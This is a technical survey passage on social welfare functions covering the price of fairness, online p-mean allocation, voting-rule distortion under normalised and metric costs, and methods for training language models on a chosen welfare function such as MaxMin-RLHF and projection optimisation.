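| Problem | Fairness ratio of the Nash optimum | Best fairness ratio | Where the Nash optimum is weakest |
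|---|---|---|---|
| Three responses worth 12, 4 and 1 | 0.444 | 0.485 | Minimum |
| Food for two people | 0.791 | 0.894 | Minimum |
| Water for 100 farmers | 0.052 | 0.313 | Sum |
| Responses A and B for 100 people | 0.020 | 0.672 | Minimum |

In the small problems, the Nash optimum is nearly as good as the best compromise, which may explain part of its reputation. With many stakeholders, it can be many times worse. The planner can't see this from the Nash calculation alone, but can detect it by computing the Nash optimum's fairness ratio, which requires only the n maxima Pₖ*.

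### The price of fairness

In 2011, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis asked how much of the total a planner gives up by choosing a fair outcome. They defined the price of fairness as the percentage of the best achievable sum that the fair outcome loses. For any convex set of utilities in which every person's largest achievable utility is the same, they proved that the price is at most

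- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for the Nash optimum, and
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for the max-min optimum.

A simple lottery shows where both formulas come from. One popular response is worth 1 to each of b stakeholders. Each of the other n − b stakeholders has a personal response, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else. Always giving the popular response yields the largest sum, b.

The Nash optimum gives the popular response with probability b/n and each personal response with probability 1/n. Its sum of utilities, as a share of the largest possible sum, is b/n + 1/b − 1/n. This share is smallest when b = √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n. The max-min optimum gives all n − b + 1 responses the same probability, so its share is n/(b(n − b + 1)). This is smallest when b = (n + 1)/2, where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

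Since b must be a whole number, for most n this lottery does not quite reach the 2011 bound for Nash welfare. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* proves that the bound is exact only when √n is a whole number, and gives the exact worst case for every n. For three or more people, the worst case is the loss in this lottery when b is the whole number that makes the loss largest.

| Stakeholders | 2011 bound, Nash | Exact worst case, Nash | 2011 bound, max-min |
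|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

With 100 stakeholders, the Nash optimum may fall short of the best sum by a factor of 5.3, and the max-min optimum by a factor of 25.5. The worst-case loss is smaller for Nash welfare, but it is still substantial in large groups, even under the favourable assumption of equal maxima. A better compromise can exist even in the worst case for Nash welfare. When 10 people out of 100 share the popular response, the Nash optimum gives that response with probability 0.1. Raising the probability to about 0.48 brings every prefix sum within a factor of 1.89 of its maximum.

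The Nash optimum can lose much more of the sum when stakeholders' maxima are unequal. With three stakeholders, it loses at most 16.7 per cent if the maxima are equal, but it loses 53 per cent in the three-response example, where they are 12, 4 and 1. According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, the loss is greatest when one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little, and this worst-case loss approaches 100 per cent as the number of people grows. For n people, the loss never exceeds 1 − 1/n, because the Nash optimum gives everyone at least 1/n of their own maximum.

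A planner can always make the maxima equal by rescaling each person's utilities, which is harmless if the numbers only record preferences but not if their units mean something. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* gives the example of donated kidneys, where planners measure benefit in quality-adjusted years of life. Rescaling would treat each patient's largest possible gain from a transplant as equal, whether it was two years or twenty, and the sum would no longer count years of life.

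### One allocation for every p-mean

Later researchers looked for a single allocation that does well under every p-mean when the planner must act before knowing all the facts. A food bank, for example, has to distribute each day's donations without knowing what will arrive the next day.

*Universal and Tight Online Algorithms for Generalized-Mean Welfare* (Barman, Khan and Maiti, 2021) studies divisible goods that arrive one at a time. The planner learns how much each person values a good when it arrives, and must divide it immediately and permanently. Each person's values for all the goods add up to 1. Under these conditions, one allocation comes within a factor proportional to √n log n of the best p-mean for every p ≤ 1.

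The algorithm splits half of each good equally among everyone and divides the other half among several target levels of utility. For each target, it gives part of that share to whoever values the good most among the people still below the target, and splits the rest among those below the target who stand to gain little from the goods not yet allocated.

This factor is much larger than the earlier theorem's logarithmic factor because the planner doesn't know which goods will arrive later. If all the goods were known in advance, an equal split would give everyone 1/n, and nobody could have more than 1. The inhomogeneity would then be at most n, so a factor of about 2 + 2 log₂ n would suffice for the whole symmetric concave class. Without that knowledge, no algorithm can achieve a factor substantially better than √n, even for the minimum utility alone.

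In the same setting, *The Long Arm of Nashian Allocation in Online p-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2025) gives new support to Nash welfare. Its main algorithm also shares half of each good equally. It gives the other half to the person whose value for the good, divided by their utility so far, is largest, which raises the product of utilities fastest.

The analysis uses a weaker form of the Nash optimality condition. Each person starts with a base utility of 1/n, representing their share of the equal split, and can have at most 1 + 1/n, so the logarithm of their utility can rise by at most log(n + 1). Under the greedy rule, the total rise in these logarithms is at least the sum of the ratios of people's utilities under any alternative allocation to their utilities under the algorithm. These ratios therefore average at most log(n + 1), which is about 4.6 for 100 people. With full knowledge,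 the Nash optimum keeps that average at or below 1.

This bound on the average is enough to make the greedy rule nearly optimal among online algorithms from just above p = 0 down to the harmonic mean, p = −1. The unavoidable loss still grows over this range, from about log n near p = 0 to about √n at p = −1. Below p = −1 the greedy rule is not enough on its own, because a good average still allows a few people to do very badly, as happened to the last person under the Nash optimum in the example with responses A and B. A second component therefore reserves part of each good for people who have little and can expect little more. The greedy rule ensures that there are only about √n of them.

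Symmetric concave welfare functions no longer conflict when a resource is worth the same to everyone eligible for it and nothing to anyone else, as Banerjee, Deo-Campo Vuong and Kleinberg (2026) assume in *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal*. Moving a unit between two eligible people then leaves total utility unchanged. Once all the arrivals are known, one allocation maximizes every prefix sum, meaning the total utility of the k worst-off people for each k. That allocation is therefore best for all of these welfare functions, with an approximation factor of exactly 1.

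The only obstacle is not knowing the future. Suppose two people are both eligible for the first unit, but only one of them will be eligible for the second. A planner who knew which one could give each person one unit. Without that knowledge, the safest choice is to split the first unit equally, because whoever gets more of it may also get the second. The final amounts are then 1.5 and 0.5. Banerjee and colleagues prove that this method, which always gives to the eligible people who have least, has the best possible worst case for every symmetric concave welfare function. Knowing in advance which function to maximise, the number of people and deliveries, and the total quantity would not improve that worst case.

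The general theorem needs convexity, which is lost when goods cannot be divided, but a similar guarantee is still possible if people agree on what the goods are worth. *Uniform Welfare Guarantees Under Identical Subadditive Valuations* (2020) assumes that everyone values every bundle of goods identically, and that a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts. One allocation then comes within a constant factor of the best p-mean for every p at or below 1. The proof uses the fact that no p-mean in this range exceeds the ordinary average. After setting aside goods of very high value, the algorithm gives everyone a bundle worth a constant fraction of the best achievable average, and therefore at least that fraction of the best p-mean.

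When people value the bundles differently, a comparable guarantee is much weaker. *Tight Approximation Algorithms for p-Mean Welfare Under Subadditive Valuations* (2020) gives an algorithm with an approximation factor of 8n, and the planner has to choose p before running it.

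## What rankings alone can guarantee (2006–2026)

In an election, all the options are known, but the ballots show only how each voter ranks them. A food bank that cannot foresee tomorrow's donations has the opposite problem, since it knows what each item is worth to each person. In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a way to measure how much welfare can be lost when a voting rule uses only rankings. They assumed that voters have utilities and rank the options accordingly. A rule's distortion is its worst-case approximation factor over all possible rankings and all utilities consistent with them.

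*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three voters rank three options *a-b-c*, *b-a-c* and *a-c-b*. Each voter's utilities add up to 1, and a lottery picks *a* with probability 1/2 and *b* and *c* with probability 1/4 each. In the worst case, the first voter values *a* and *b* equally and *c* not at all, the second values only *b*, and the third is indifferent. Option *b* then has a total utility of 11/6, while the lottery's expected total is 23/24, so the distortion, which is the ratio of the two, is 1.91. The best lottery for these rankings picks *a* with a probability of about 59 per cent and *b* otherwise, and its distortion is 1.54.

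If utilities can be anything, rankings are almost useless for maximising their sum. Choosing uniformly at random among m options always achieves at least 1/m of the best sum, because the best option has probability 1/m. No rule can guarantee much more, because when every option is some voter's favourite, at least one has probability at most 1/m, and the voter who favours it may care far more than everyone else together. Researchers have therefore assumed either that all voters' utilities are on the same scale or that a voter's dissatisfaction with an option can be treated as a distance.

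### Normalised utilities

The usual normalisation makes each voter's utilities add up to 1. The distortion of a deterministic rule, which always picks a single option, then grows in proportion to m². Plurality, which picks the option with the most first places, has a distortion of at most m², because its winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters and each of them values it at 1/m or more.

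To see why no deterministic rule does much better, suppose there are ten options and nine equal-sized groups of voters. Each group has its own favourite, and all nine share the same second choice. If the rule picks the shared option, everyone may value only their favourite, so the total utility of the chosen option is zero. If the rule picks one group's favourite, that group may be indifferent among all ten options while the other groups divide their utility equally between their own favourite and the shared option. The shared option then has 41 times the total utility of the winner.

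Randomising reduces the growth of distortion from m² to √m, but no further. Suppose 100 voters each have a different favourite and are divided into ten groups of ten. Each group shares a different second choice, so there are 110 options. Any lottery gives at least one of the ten shared options a probability of 1/10 or less. Suppose the members of that group approve of both their favourite and the shared option, all other voters approve only of their favourite, and each approved option is worth 1. The shared option has a total of 10 and every other option has at most 1, so the lottery's expected total is at most 1.9 and its distortion is at least 10/1.9, or about 5.3. When each voter's utilities add up to 1, the corresponding lower bound is ½√m.

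### The stable lottery rule

For several years, the best rules known came close to √m distortion without reaching it. One of them, the harmonic rule, gives an option 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on. Half the time it draws an option with probability proportional to its points, and otherwise it draws one uniformly at random. Its distortion grows like √(m log m). Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues removed the logarithm with the stable lottery rule, which borrows an idea from committee elections.

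A committee here is a set of √m of the m options. A voter is unrepresented with respect to an option if they prefer it to every committee member. A stable lottery draws the committee at random so that, for each option, fewer than n/√m of the n voters are unrepresented on average.

Such a lottery always exists. The proof uses a game in which one player draws a committee and an opponent names an option, trying to maximize the share of voters who strictly prefer it to every committee member. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the first player can do as well by committing to a lottery first as by choosing one after seeing the opponent's probabilities. A player who sees those probabilities can draw √m options independently from the same distribution. The opponent's option is then one of √m + 1 independent draws from that distribution, so a given voter strictly prefers it to all the others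 with probability at most 1/(√m + 1).

With probability 1/2, the rule draws a committee from the stable lottery and picks one of its members uniformly at random. Otherwise, it picks uniformly from all m options. Let W* be the total utility of the best option.

1. If a voter ranks some member of the committee at least as high as the best option, the members together are worth at least as much to that voter as the best option is. For an unrepresented voter, the shortfall is at most 1.
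2. The members' combined utility, summed over all voters, is therefore at least W* − n/√m on average. Picking one of the √m members gives at least W*/√m − n/m.
3. The uniform draw gives every voter at least 1/m, so it gives a total of at least n/m.

Adding the last two bounds cancels n/m and leaves W*/√m. The coin toss halves this bound, so the distortion is at most 2√m. With 100 options, the distortion is at most 20, and no rule can guarantee less than 5. The same proof works if each voter's favourite option has utility 1, because it requires only that no utility exceeds 1 and that each voter's utilities add up to at least 1.

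The rule raises total welfare by leaving few voters unrepresented. A large group whose favourites have little chance of being chosen may have the strongest feelings, so ignoring it is risky even for a planner who cares only about the total.

### Exact figures for a few options

These growth rates are of little use when there are only four or five options. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, calculated exact figures for scoring rules, which award points for each place in a voter's ranking. A deterministic scoring rule picks the option with the most points, and a randomised one picks each option with probability proportional to its points.

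| Distortion with | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any randomised rule, at least | 1.50 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| Best randomised scoring rule | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
| Points of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … (randomised) | 1.56 | 1.99 | 2.35 | 2.68 |
| A random voter's favourite | 1.52 | 2.16 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Best deterministic scoring rule found | 3.00 | 5.50 | 8.33 | 11.42 |

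OpenAI's survey asked people to rank four responses to each prompt. For four options, the best randomised scoring rule gives 72 per cent of the points to first place, 20 per cent to second, 7 per cent to third and almost none to last.

The calculations rely on the fact that, for any rankings and any lottery, the worst-case utilities are dichotomous, meaning that each voter divides their utility equally among their top few options and gives the rest nothing. Every other utility function that fits the ranking is a weighted average of dichotomous ones, so it cannot be worse than all of them. This fact also led to a smaller linear program for finding the best lottery for a given set of rankings. With 1,000 voters and 50 options, it ran 11 to 32 times as fast as the previous method. For most types of data with 60 options, the previous method did not finish within three hours, while the new one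 took less than 150 seconds.

### Nash welfare needs only a logarithm

The sum of utilities is hard to approximate because rankings do not show who cares most. Nash welfare avoids this difficulty because its approximation factor does not depend on anyone's unit of utility. Rankings still do not show how much a voter prefers their first choice to their second, but this worsens the approximation by only a logarithmic factor.

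Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues proved this by relaxing proportional fairness, the condition that the Nash optimum meets exactly. A lottery is α-proportionally fair if switching to any other lottery multiplies people's utilities by at most α on average. To bound that average from rankings alone, let Hᵢ(a) be the total probability that the lottery gives to option a and to everything voter i ranks above it. Each of those options is worth at least as much to the voter as a, so

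uᵢ(a)/Uᵢ ≤ 1/Hᵢ(a).

The result needs no normalisation because the voter's unit of utility cancels. The bound is exact in the worst case, when the voter values all of those options equally and the others at zero. The remaining step is to find a lottery that keeps the average of 1/Hᵢ(a) over all voters small for every option a.

The proof is another game, in which the planner chooses a lottery and an opponent chooses a. The average is a convex function of the lottery's probabilities, so the minimax theorem lets the planner respond to the opponent's probabilities instead of moving first. The planner copies those probabilities half the time and picks uniformly otherwise. Take any voter, and let Tⱼ be the probability that the planner's lottery picks one of that voter's top j options, with T₀ = 0. The opponent's probability for the j-th option is at most 2(Tⱼ − Tⱼ₋₁), so the expected value of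 1/Hᵢ(a) is at most

2 Σ (Tⱼ − Tⱼ₋₁)/Tⱼ ≤ 2(1 + ln(1/T₁)) ≤ 2(1 + ln 2m).

The first term of the sum is 1, and each later term is at most ln Tⱼ − ln Tⱼ₋₁, so the intermediate logarithms cancel and leave a single one. The last step holds because the uniform half gives every option a probability of at least 1/(2m). The bound is 12.6 for 100 options and 21.8 for 10,000.

A geometric mean never exceeds an ordinary average, so the same bound holds for Nash welfare, and its distortion is at most 2(1 + ln 2m).

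The result also protects groups. A lottery is in the core if no group, given a share of the probability equal to its share of the voters, can make some of its members better off and none worse off while leaving the rest unused. Under an α-proportionally fair lottery, no group can use its share to multiply all its members' utilities by α and do even better for one of them. Suppose a fifth of the voters could do this with a fifth of the probability. Using the full probability in the same way would multiply their utilities by 5α, and one member's by more. The average factor over all voters would then exceed α, even if everyone outside the group got nothing, and α-proportional fairness rules this out.

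No rule based on rankings alone can avoid a logarithmic loss. Suppose eight voters have eight different favourites, pairs of voters share a second choice, groups of four share a third, and all eight share a fourth. Every voter approves of the same number of options from the top of their ranking, but the planner does not know that number. If voters approve of only one option, the best plan is to spread the probability over the eight favourites. If they approve of four, choosing the shared fourth choice fully satisfies everyone. A lottery has to divide its probability among the four levels, and for at least one of the four possible approval numbers it achieves less than half of the best Nash welfare. With more levels, the unavoidable factor grows like ½ log₂ m.

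### The minimum, and the whole class

Rankings help far less with max-min welfare. A uniform lottery has a factor of at most m, and Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues show that no rule improves on that growth rate, even with normalised utilities. In the earlier example with ten options and nine groups that share a second choice, some group's favourite has a probability of at most 1/9. If that group values nothing else, its members get at most 1/9. If the other groups value their favourite and the shared option equally, choosing that group's favourite with probability 1/3 and the shared option with probability 2/3 would give every voter at least 1/3. The factor is therefore at least 3 here, and at least (m − 1)/3 in general.

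This also settles the growth rate for the whole class of symmetric concave welfare functions, since the class includes the minimum. The uniform lottery gives every voter at least 1/m of what they would get under any other lottery, so its factor is at most m for every function in the class. A rule that uses the rankings can do better on the sum or on Nash welfare, but its worst-case factor for the whole class at once grows as fast as that of the uniform lottery, which ignores the rankings.

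### Costs that are distances

The second assumption gives much stronger results. It is that voters and options lie in a common space, where the distance between a voter and an option measures how bad that option is for the voter. The distance may be physical, as when a town chooses a site for a library, or political. The rule uses only each voter's ranking of the options from nearest to farthest, not the distances themselves. The distances need no normalisation because they are all in the same unit.

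*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) illustrates the limits with two voters who disagree about two options 4 kilometres apart. One voter may live at their favourite and the other halfway between the options, which makes the total distance 2 kilometres for one option and 6 for the other. The same rankings also fit the case where the voters' situations are swapped, so whichever option a deterministic rule picks may have three times the total distance of the other. Tossing a coin gives an expected total of 4 kilometres, twice the minimum.

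Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala (2017), in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules*, asked whether a rule could do well on the largest cost, the sum of the two largest costs, and so on up to the total. The cost factor of a choice is the largest of its ratios to the best possible value of each of these sums. In their example three voters rank three options 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, with these costs:

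| Option | First voter | Second voter | Third voter | Largest cost | Two largest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Option 3 is best on every measure. Option 1 is worse by factors of 3, 2.5 and 3, so its cost factor is 3. The rankings form a cycle and give no reason to prefer one option to another. Whichever option a rule picks, the costs could make that option as bad as option 1 is here. Choosing uniformly at random gives an expected total cost of 4, twice the minimum.

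### Why a constant factor is possible

For any voters v and w and any options x and z, the triangle inequality implies that

d(v, x) ≤ d(v, z) + d(w, z) + d(w, x).

The right side is the length of a detour from v to x through z and w. If w is close to both options, the options must be close to each other, so no other voter can find one much worse than the other.

Costs in general lack this property, so no fixed factor is possible for them. In the earlier example of two clinics for two towns and one remote resident, people in town A travel zero kilometres whether the second clinic goes to town B or to the remote place. If costs were distances to a plan, being at zero distance from both plans would make the plans equally good for everybody. But the remote resident travels 100 kilometres if the clinic goes to town B and zero if it goes to the remote place. The inequality fails because each person's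 cost is the distance to the nearer of two clinics, not to a single point.

With the inequality, a majority vote gives a bound on costs. Suppose at least half the voters prefer x to z. Pair each voter v who prefers z with a different voter w who prefers x. Since w is at least as close to x as to z, the inequality gives d(v, x) ≤ d(v, z) + 2d(w, z). Voters who prefer x have no greater cost under x than under z. The sum of the k largest costs under x is therefore at most three times the sum of the k largest costs under z.

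Copeland's rule picks the option that beats the most others in pairwise majority votes. If its winner x loses to an option z, then x beats some option y that beats z. Let Cₖ be the sum of the k largest costs. A similar pairing then gives Cₖ(x) ≤ Cₖ(y) + 2Cₖ(z). Since Cₖ(y) ≤ 3Cₖ(z), the cost factor is at most 5.

Random dictatorship, which picks the favourite of a randomly drawn voter, has an expected cost factor of at most 3. For any option z, each voter is at least as close to their favourite as to z, so their favourite is at most twice as far from z as they are. Switching from z to a random voter's favourite therefore raises anyone's cost, on average, by at most twice the average cost of z. For k people the total increase is at most 2Cₖ(z), because the mean of the k largest costs is at least the overall average.

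For a deterministic rule, a cost factor of α gives a guarantee for every symmetric convex measure of cost that never falls when a cost rises and is zero when all costs are zero. If everyone's cost under the winner were divided by α, the winner would be at least as good as any other option by that measure. The winner's total cost, largest cost and root mean square cost are therefore each within a factor of α of the minimum. For the sum of squares, the factor is α², which is 25 for Copeland.

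Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala show that this step fails for lotteries. Suppose 99 voters stand at one option, one voter stands at the other, one unit away, and the measure is the square of the total cost. The first option scores 1. The second has a total cost of 99 and scores 9,801. Random dictatorship picks the second with a probability of 1 per cent, so its expected score is 99. The guarantee fails because each outcome is scored before averaging. If a planner applies the measure to expected costs instead, the guarantee holds with α = 3, because the argument for random dictatorship also applies to each voter's expected cost, even in comparison with other lotteries.

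### Later rules

*Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, 2020) introduced Plurality Matching, a rule with a cost factor of 3, compared with Copeland's 5. The rule selects an option x for which it is possible to choose a different partner for each voter, so that every voter ranks x at least as high as their partner's favourite. Voters may be their own partners. The paper's main lemma proves that such an option always exists.

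If v's partner is w, then v is at least as close to x as to w's favourite. By the triangle inequality through z and w, the distance from v to that favourite is at most d(v, z) + 2d(w, z), since w is no further from the favourite than from z. Summing over any k voters gives a total distance to x of at most 3Cₖ(z). So whenever costs are distances, a single option is within a factor of 3 of the minimum on each of these sums, and a planner can find it without knowing any of the distances.

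No deterministic rule can guarantee a cost factor below 3, even when voters nearly agree. Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules*, consider an election in which all voters but one prefer the winner. The dissenter's cost may be 3 under the winner and 1 under the alternative, while everybody else's cost is 1 under both. With 100 voters, choosing the winner over the alternative raises the total cost by only 2 per cent but triples the largest cost. The paper proves that any option's cost factor exceeds its distortion for the total cost by at most 2. The cost factor of the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, therefore grows no faster than log m, while those of plurality and Borda count grow in proportion to m.

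Lotteries can do better than 3 on the total. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala conjectured that some randomised rule achieves 2, but later work showed that none can go below about 2.11. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), a rule published in 2024 was the first to beat 3 by a fixed margin, achieving 2.753. Frank and Ye independently improved this to 2.5 in 2026, and Shah then reached 2.1441. Shah used the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to obtain the proofs, then checked them. Shah's rule is related to the stable lottery. It limits how often a random voter prefers any given option to the best of a random number of draws from the lottery.

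Such rules can be hard to explain to voters, so *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) limits the randomness to a uniform draw from a short list. The list's length does not depend on the size of the election, and the distortion still falls below 3. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (2026) reduces the draw to two options.

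### Rules for both assumptions

A rule that works well when costs are distances can fail badly when utilities are normalised, and vice versa. When many groups share a second choice, that option beats each group's favourite by a majority, so Copeland's rule picks it. This is a reasonable compromise if costs are distances, but with normalised utilities the option may be worth nothing to anybody. The stable lottery rule has the opposite weakness. If all the voters are located at one option, the minimum cost is zero, but the rule still picks an option uniformly at random half the time.

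*Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) introduces two rules, Pruned Plurality Veto and the Truncated Harmonic Rule, that do well under either assumption. The table shows how distortion grows with the number of options, m, and the number of voters, n.

| Rule | Total cost, when costs are distances | Sum of normalised utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Constant | No finite bound |
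| Plurality Matching | Constant | At least n/m |
| Pruned Plurality Veto | Constant | m² |
| Random dictatorship | Constant | m√m |
| Stable lottery rule | No finite bound | √m |
| Truncated Harmonic Rule | Constant | √m, up to a logarithmic factor |

The two new rules match the best growth rates for deterministic and randomised rules, apart from the logarithm, but they need complete rankings. If voters name only their favourite, any randomised rule that guarantees a constant factor for distances has a distortion of at least order m√m for normalised utilities. A rule without that guarantee can achieve order m.

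### Which assumption fits opinions about a model's answers?

Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah warn that it can be hard to tell in advance whether costs behave like distances. Voters may care about things the space leaves out, such as whom they trust, and a cost may grow faster than the distance. For a model's answers, the assumption is most plausible when people differ along a few shared dimensions, such as length or formality, and their dislike grows at a similar rate as answers move away from their ideal.

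The assumption that losses behave like distances is least plausible when the stakes differ. In the college example, leaving out Pell Grants may make no difference to a student from a high-income family but leave a poorer student much worse off. Distances do not allow this, because two answers that are both close to one student must be close to each other, so another student cannot be close to one and far from the other. The three-response example also breaks the assumption if each stakeholder's loss is measured as the utility they lose compared with their favourite response. The third stakeholder loses only 1 under either the first or the second response. If losses were distances, the first stakeholder could then lose at most 2 by getting the second response, but the actual loss is 12.

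Normalised utilities can describe any ranking, but normalising removes differences in how much people have at stake. People whose utilities total 12, 4 and 1 all end up with a total of 1. If a developer normalises separately for every prompt, someone with a slight preference about an answer counts as much as someone who depends on it. That may be defensible as a rule about equal influence, but it is a weak basis for claiming that the policy nearly maximises total welfare. The scale also depends on which responses are being compared. A person who likes five of them equally can give each only a fifth of what another person gives a single favourite.

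The logarithmic guarantee for Nash welfare needs neither assumption, only a meaningful zero for utility and rankings that reflect people's utilities. This makes it the most credible of these results for opinions about answers. But it protects the geometric mean, and it protects groups in proportion to their size, so one person with an unusual need may still get very little.

Developers could also ask for more than rankings. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Georgios Amanatidis and others, which shows that when utilities are normalised, asking each person for the numerical values of roughly log² m options is enough to achieve constant distortion on the sum. Noisy pairwise comparisons, the usual data in model training, can also contain some information about how strong people's preferences are.

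## Training language models on one chosen welfare function (2022–2026)

RLHF fits a scoring function, called a reward function, to people's comparisons of responses, and its scores stand in for utilities. The usual statistical model assumes that the chance that a person chooses one response over another depends on the gap between their scores. Since 2022, researchers have fitted separate reward functions for different people or groups, which lets them pick a welfare function and train a language model to maximise it.

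### Ranking consensus statements

In an early attempt at DeepMind, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write statements that a divided group could endorse (*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*). UK participants in groups of four or five each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model read the opinions and drafted statements. Participants then rated each statement's quality and how far they agreed with it.

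The researchers used these ratings in two ways. They trained the drafting model further on the statements that people rated highly for quality. They also trained a reward model to predict a person's agreement with a statement from that person's written opinion. A new question then goes through four steps:

1. The drafting model writes 16 statements.
2. The reward model predicts how much each group member would agree with each statement.
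3. A p-mean combines the predictions for each statement into one score.
4. The group receives the statement with the highest score.

Because the welfare function enters only at the third step, a developer can change p without retraining either model.

When the third step used the plain average, more than 70 per cent of the time participants preferred the system's statements to those of a model that had only been prompted. They preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65 per cent of the time. In 41 per cent of cases where a question had split a group, one of the system's statements won unanimous support. Members whose opinions the model had not seen agreed with the statements less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, so the statements depended on who was in the group.

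A further experiment compared statements chosen by the mean, the product and the minimum of predicted agreement. The researchers expected each rule's statements to score best on that rule's own measure, but none did. Statements chosen by the mean even had a higher minimum than those chosen by the minimum, and this was the only reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues suspect that choosing by the mean already raises the lowest ratings, so all three rules select similar statements.

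Prediction errors may also have contributed. Averaging five predictions cancels some of the errors, but the minimum is a single prediction. Choosing the statement with the highest predicted minimum therefore tends to favor statements for which the reward model overestimates the main dissenter's approval.

The reward model also has no fixed zero point for each person's scores. It learns only from pairs of statements rated by the same person, and adding a constant to all of one person's scores changes none of those comparisons. Such constants do not affect how statements rank by the sum of scores, but they can change how statements rank by the minimum or product. The researchers assumed that scores were comparable between people, which their training data could not establish.

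### A reward function for each group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds the welfare function into training itself. It fits a reward function r₉ to each group g and trains the model to make the smallest expected reward as large as possible. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, write the objective as

maximise, over policies π, the smallest value over g of E[r₉(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

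The last term is a penalty whose strength is set by β. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty is the same for every group, so at any moment only the group with the lowest expected reward affects the objective.

Suppose 90 per cent of users belong to one group and 10 per cent to another. Response A is worth 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, and response B is the reverse. Without the KL penalty, the best policies are as follows.

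| Objective | Probability of A | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over people | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Nash welfare over people | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Minimum over groups | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Maximizing the minimum halves the majority's reward to give the minority an equal amount per person. The result would be the same even if the minority were 1 per cent of users, because the minimum does not depend on group size.

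If we add a response worth 0.95 to everyone, always giving it is best under all three objectives, and the majority loses only 0.05 compared with always getting A. How much the majority must give up to protect a minority therefore depends heavily on whether the model can write something that suits both groups. A consensus statement is an attempt to do that, which fits DeepMind's result.

Two other methods from 2024 combine group rewards in different ways. Park and colleagues drew on social choice theory, while Zhong and colleagues covered Nash welfare and the other p-means with p at most 1. Network engineers call these alpha-fair functions, where alpha is 1 − p. According to Xiong and Singh, Zhong and colleagues' method learns the reward functions separately, merges them into one reward and trains the model on it, so changing p means training the model again.

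Merging rewards by taking the p-mean of each response separately can also change the objective. In the three-response example, with values 12, 4 and 1, the p-means at p = 1/2 are 12/9, 4/9 and 1/9. A model trained on these merged rewards would always give the first response, as it would under the utilitarian sum. The lottery that maximises the same p-mean of expected utilities gives the first response 71 per cent of the time.

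Some researchers nevertheless take the ex post view and score each outcome before averaging. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) do so for systems that act over many steps in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that maximising the expected Nash welfare of a run is at least as hard as dividing indivisible goods to maximise Nash welfare, and that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P equals NP. By contrast, efficient methods exist for maximising the Nash welfare of expected rewards.

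### Projection optimisation, step by step

Weighted sums of rewards are easy to optimise. With the KL penalty, the best policy for a reward function r gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). If r is a weighted sum of rewards r₁, …, rₘ, and the weights w₁, …, wₘ add up to 1, the exponential splits into a product:

π(y) is proportional to π₁(y)^w₁ × … × πₘ(y)^wₘ,

where πᵢ is the best policy for rᵢ alone. A developer who has trained one policy per reward can therefore get the best policy for any weights by multiplying probabilities, without further training. No such formula exists for the other p-means.

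Xiong and Singh get around this by turning a p-mean into a series of weighted sums. Their practical method works like this:

1. Train one policy for each reward function.
2. Choose p and a target level c. The target set contains every list of rewards whose p-mean is at least c, and it is convex when p is at most 1.
3. Estimate the expected rewards of the current policy.
4. Find the nearest point in the target set. The gaps between that point and the current rewards, scaled to add up to 1, are the new weights.
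5. Average these weights with those from earlier rounds, and combine the trained policies using the result.
6. Repeat from the third step.

In the theoretical version, the developer uses each round's weights directly, averages the estimated rewards, and ends with an even mixture of the policies from all rounds. In the earlier example with two groups and responses A and B, now with a target minimum reward of 0.5, a policy that always gives A has rewards (1, 0). The nearest point in the target set is (1, 0.5), so only the minority's reward falls short, and the next round puts all the weight on it. The resulting policy always gives B and has rewards (0, 1). The average over the two rounds is (0.5, 0.5), which is in the target set.

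When p is 1 and c is high enough, the weights never change, so the method reduces to ordinary training on a weighted sum. When p is between minus infinity and 1, the method gives low rewards more weight without ignoring the others.

The method needs a good guess for c. If c is the highest level that any policy can reach, a policy that reaches it is optimal. If c is higher, the method finds the policy closest to the target set in straight-line distance, which need not have the highest p-mean. For the minimum with three rewards, Xiong and Singh show that an error of 0.1 in c can lower the achieved minimum by at most 0.27.

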